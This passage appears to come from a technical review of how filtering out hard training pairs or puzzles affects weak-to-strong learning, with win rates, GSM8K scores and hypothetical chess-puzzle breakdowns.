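Dropping the harder half of the pairs raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The resulting models tended to write longer answers, but most of the gain remained after correcting for length.

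Wrong labels could explain this result, because a pair with the wrong preference is also hard to predict. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in one data set, which did not help. But reversing all of those labels would help only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, 70% would be wrong after the reversal. Reversing only the labels that a separate model judged to be wrong gave a small improvement. Mislabelling doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

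Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model. The chess control fits this pattern, since an easier mix helped the smaller students and hurt the larger ones. A 7B model did slightly worse when a 3B model ranked the pairs by difficulty than when it used its own ranking. A weak judge's filter may likewise discard items that are too hard for the judge but suitable for the student.

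*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) found the opposite in reinforcement learning. Training each of three models on the tenth of GSM8K problems it solved least often raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by only 3 to 15. A model soon solves the easy problems on every attempt, and once all attempts earn the same reward, it learns nothing more from them.

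But Pikus and colleagues had the right answers to their hard problems, and those are the answers a weak teacher is least able to supply. Their result supports paying for true labels on hard items, but it doesn't show that a filter should keep more of the teacher's own labels.

### Scores on the hard items themselves

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse on hard items. Gao and colleagues measured success mainly by how often a judge preferred the models' answers when responding to general requests. On the math benchmark GSM8K, all four models did worse after training on the easier half of the pairs than after training on all of them. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% instead of 30.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing hard examples, many of which involved mathematics, and partly to answers in the wrong format. Training on the easiest 60% of the pairs raised Mistral-7B's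 score to 28.6%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not report the chess students' scores by puzzle rating. If half the test puzzles were easy and half hard, the 14B student could have reached its 44.1% by solving 70.2% of the easy puzzles and 18% of the hard ones, while the student with true labels could have reached its 39.9% by solving 55.8% and 24%. In that case, the filter would have improved the average but made the student worse at hard puzzles. The published averages are equally compatible with a gain at every difficulty level.

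There is some reason to suspect that filtering hurts accuracy on hard puzzles. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, training only on easy chess puzzles did not help models with the hardest ones. The larger OLMo2 students also scored 12 or 13 points lower than they did with true labels, although about 93% of the labels that passed their filter were right. So few wrong labels seem unlikely to account for the gap, and a lack of hard puzzles in the filtered training data is one possible cause. Every test puzzle already has a rating, so the researchers could check this by sorting their existing results by difficulty, without training another model.
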